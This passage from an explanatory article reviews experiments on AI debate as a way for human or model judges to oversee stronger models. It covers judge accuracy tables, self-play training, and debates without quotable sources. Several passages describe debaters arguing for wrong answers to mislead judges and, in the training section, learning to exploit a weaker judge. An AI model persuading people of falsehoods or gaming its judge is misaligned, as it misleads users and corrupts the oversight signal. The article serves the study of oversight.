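where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates between people, and between −1.16 and −1.24 with a single human advocate or with GPT-4 in either role. By this measure, only the debates between people were worth the judge's time.

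The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in this experiment and in Khan and colleagues' later one. The consultants argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

| Debaters or advocate | Judge | Debate | Single advocate | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
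| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so judges were not simply reading it in instalments.

GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It supplied less than half as much new quoted material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and used another model to pick the most persuasive.

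Khan and colleagues' human judges were not typical readers, because the researchers kept only 21 of 30 recruits after training, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. The researchers also measured the accuracy of people without help on a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. Debate's ten-point advantage over a single advocate is more reliable because both were tested on the same questions.

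### How often the single advocate is wrong

Comparing debate with a single advocate who is wrong half the time favours debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, called the single advocate a weak baseline for this reason, although debate beat it in their tests with model judges too. They said it would be strong evidence for debate if judges who saw one did significantly better than judges who had neither the article nor a debate, or even as well as judges who could read the article. They reported finding neither result.

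Michael and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much the advocate's accuracy matters. Their judges were right 60% of the time when a person argued alone for the wrong answer. If exactly half the advocates were wrong, the overall figure of 74% means that judges were right about 88% of the time when the advocate was right. For an advocate that is right in a share a of cases, this gives

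judge's accuracy = 0.88 × a + 0.60 × (1 − a)

| Advocate is right | Judge with single advocate | Judge with debate | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| 75% | 81% | 84% | 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 84% | 90% |

On these assumptions, debate is the best of the three if the model is right less than about 84% of the time. Above that, accepting the model's answers is better. People who knew a model was usually right would probably judge its answers differently, so the exact threshold means little. But a user with an easy question and a good model may gain nothing from hearing the other side.

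But accepting every answer gives a developer no signal for training a model. Kenton and colleagues also let models choose which answer to defend, as models would in ordinary use. The judge's decisions were then less likely to reinforce wrong answers in debate than with a single advocate.

### Whether the debaters need to reply to each other

Debate gives the judge evidence from both sides and lets each side answer the other. Two experiments with model judges suggest that much of the benefit comes from the evidence. Khan and colleagues found that judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The arguments seemed to help the debater with the wrong answer.

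In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024), the judge also read separate cases for the two answers, without a debate.

| What the judge read | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One case | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Separate cases for both answers | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all the gain came from seeing both cases. The debaters' replies may have helped a little on the harder ones, but judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, so the value of the exchange is doubtful. A product could get much of the benefit by showing the best quotation for each answer, which is easier to produce and quicker to read than a debate. DeepMind's raters didn't benefit from seeing cases for both verdicts, though that was a weak test of the idea.

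### Rewarding debaters for winning

If training for approval makes a model better at defending its wrong answers, giving it an equally trained opponent might cancel the effect. Khan and colleagues tested this without training, by having a model that could not see the story select the most persuasive of several drafts. The model judge became less accurate as single advocates became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

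Khan and colleagues explained the difference using Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Each debater received one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Debaters that were more persuasive overall had a larger gap between the two ratings, so greater skill helped the side with the right answer more. All the models had already been trained to be helpful and honest, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for deceptive models.

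Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by debating copies of itself. This made the judge, also a language model, more accurate, but training a single advocate to persuade had no similar effect.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and describes mixed results from more recent training experiments. In a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking with debate training than with a standard method that uses feedback from a model. An opponent can expose a false claim, but if a certain style of argument persuades the judge too easily, both debaters can learn to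 use it.

### Debates without a source to quote

In tasks other than reading tests, the judge may know as much as the debaters, or there may be no text that settles the matter. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks. GPT-4 was less accurate as a judge than when it answered the questions directly, except on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Weaker judges were no more accurate when the debaters were stronger. Khan and colleagues also warned that without verified quotations, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was true.

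Carro and colleagues tested people under conditions close to these. They chose ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words and had no shared text to quote from. People chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments.

| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
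|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have been regression to the mean. The nine-point gap between the final scores could also be due to chance. The scores are consistent with group sizes of 92 and 80, which would give the gap a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

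Two other groups read debates and then discussed them. After the reading, accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither change was significant alone, but together with the first group's result they make it fairly likely that reading a debate helps somewhat. Discussing the debate afterwards made almost no difference.

Even so, people remained far less accurate than in the experiments with hidden stories. The two kinds of study used different questions and selected judges differently, so the missing quotations may explain only part of the gap. Confidence also predicted accuracy less well. People were at least 85% confident in about 28% of their judgments, and 75% of those were right. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those were right.

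Debate can work even when judges have strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. Language models given similar personal profiles and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues found less reason to rely on model judges. When the models were not assigned a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheap model could therefore get worse training labels than the model would have produced without a debate.

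### What the opponent has to find

Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. With a single advocate, 74% of these errors involved evidence that the judge had failed to draw out. In one case, the question was why nobody in a small town had heard of a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer was that he was a visitor from another star system, but the advocate argued that he was using a false name and quoted several townspeople who didn't know him. The judge asked directly whether he might be an interstellar visitor, but the advocate never quoted the line about "visiting every habitable star system", which an opponent could have used to settle the question.

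An opponent helps only if it picks the right quotation. In debates, 67% of the judges' errors involved poor use of evidence by the side with the right answer. One question was what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. Paul says he is looking for meat, and the narrator then says he himself is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's words and attributed them to Paul. The debater with the right answer objected but kept repeating Paul's line about meat, which didn't show who had mentioned the tourists. Quoting the next line in the story, in which Paul frowns and complains that the tourists could spoil good meat, would have made that clear. The judge chose the wrong answer, with 55% confidence.

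Some answers don't rest on any one passage. In 26% of the errors in debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Longer debates may not solve this, since model judges did best after one or two rounds in tests that ran up to six. Michael and colleagues also worry that debaters could make arguments too complex for the judge to follow.

Debate should therefore work well if the woman asks what the Task Force advises for someone of her age. One sentence answers that question, and a competent opponent could find it. If she asks whether the benefits of aspirin outweigh the risks, one model could quote the reduction in heart attacks and the other the increase in bleeding. Both figures would be accurate, and she would learn more from the two together than from either alone, but she still couldn't weigh the benefit against the risk.

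She would also need to know that the Task Force deserves more trust than other sources. In the experiments, both debaters quoted the same story, which was true by definition. On the open web, one debater could quote the Task Force while the other quoted a company that sells aspirin, and the software would mark both quotations as verified.
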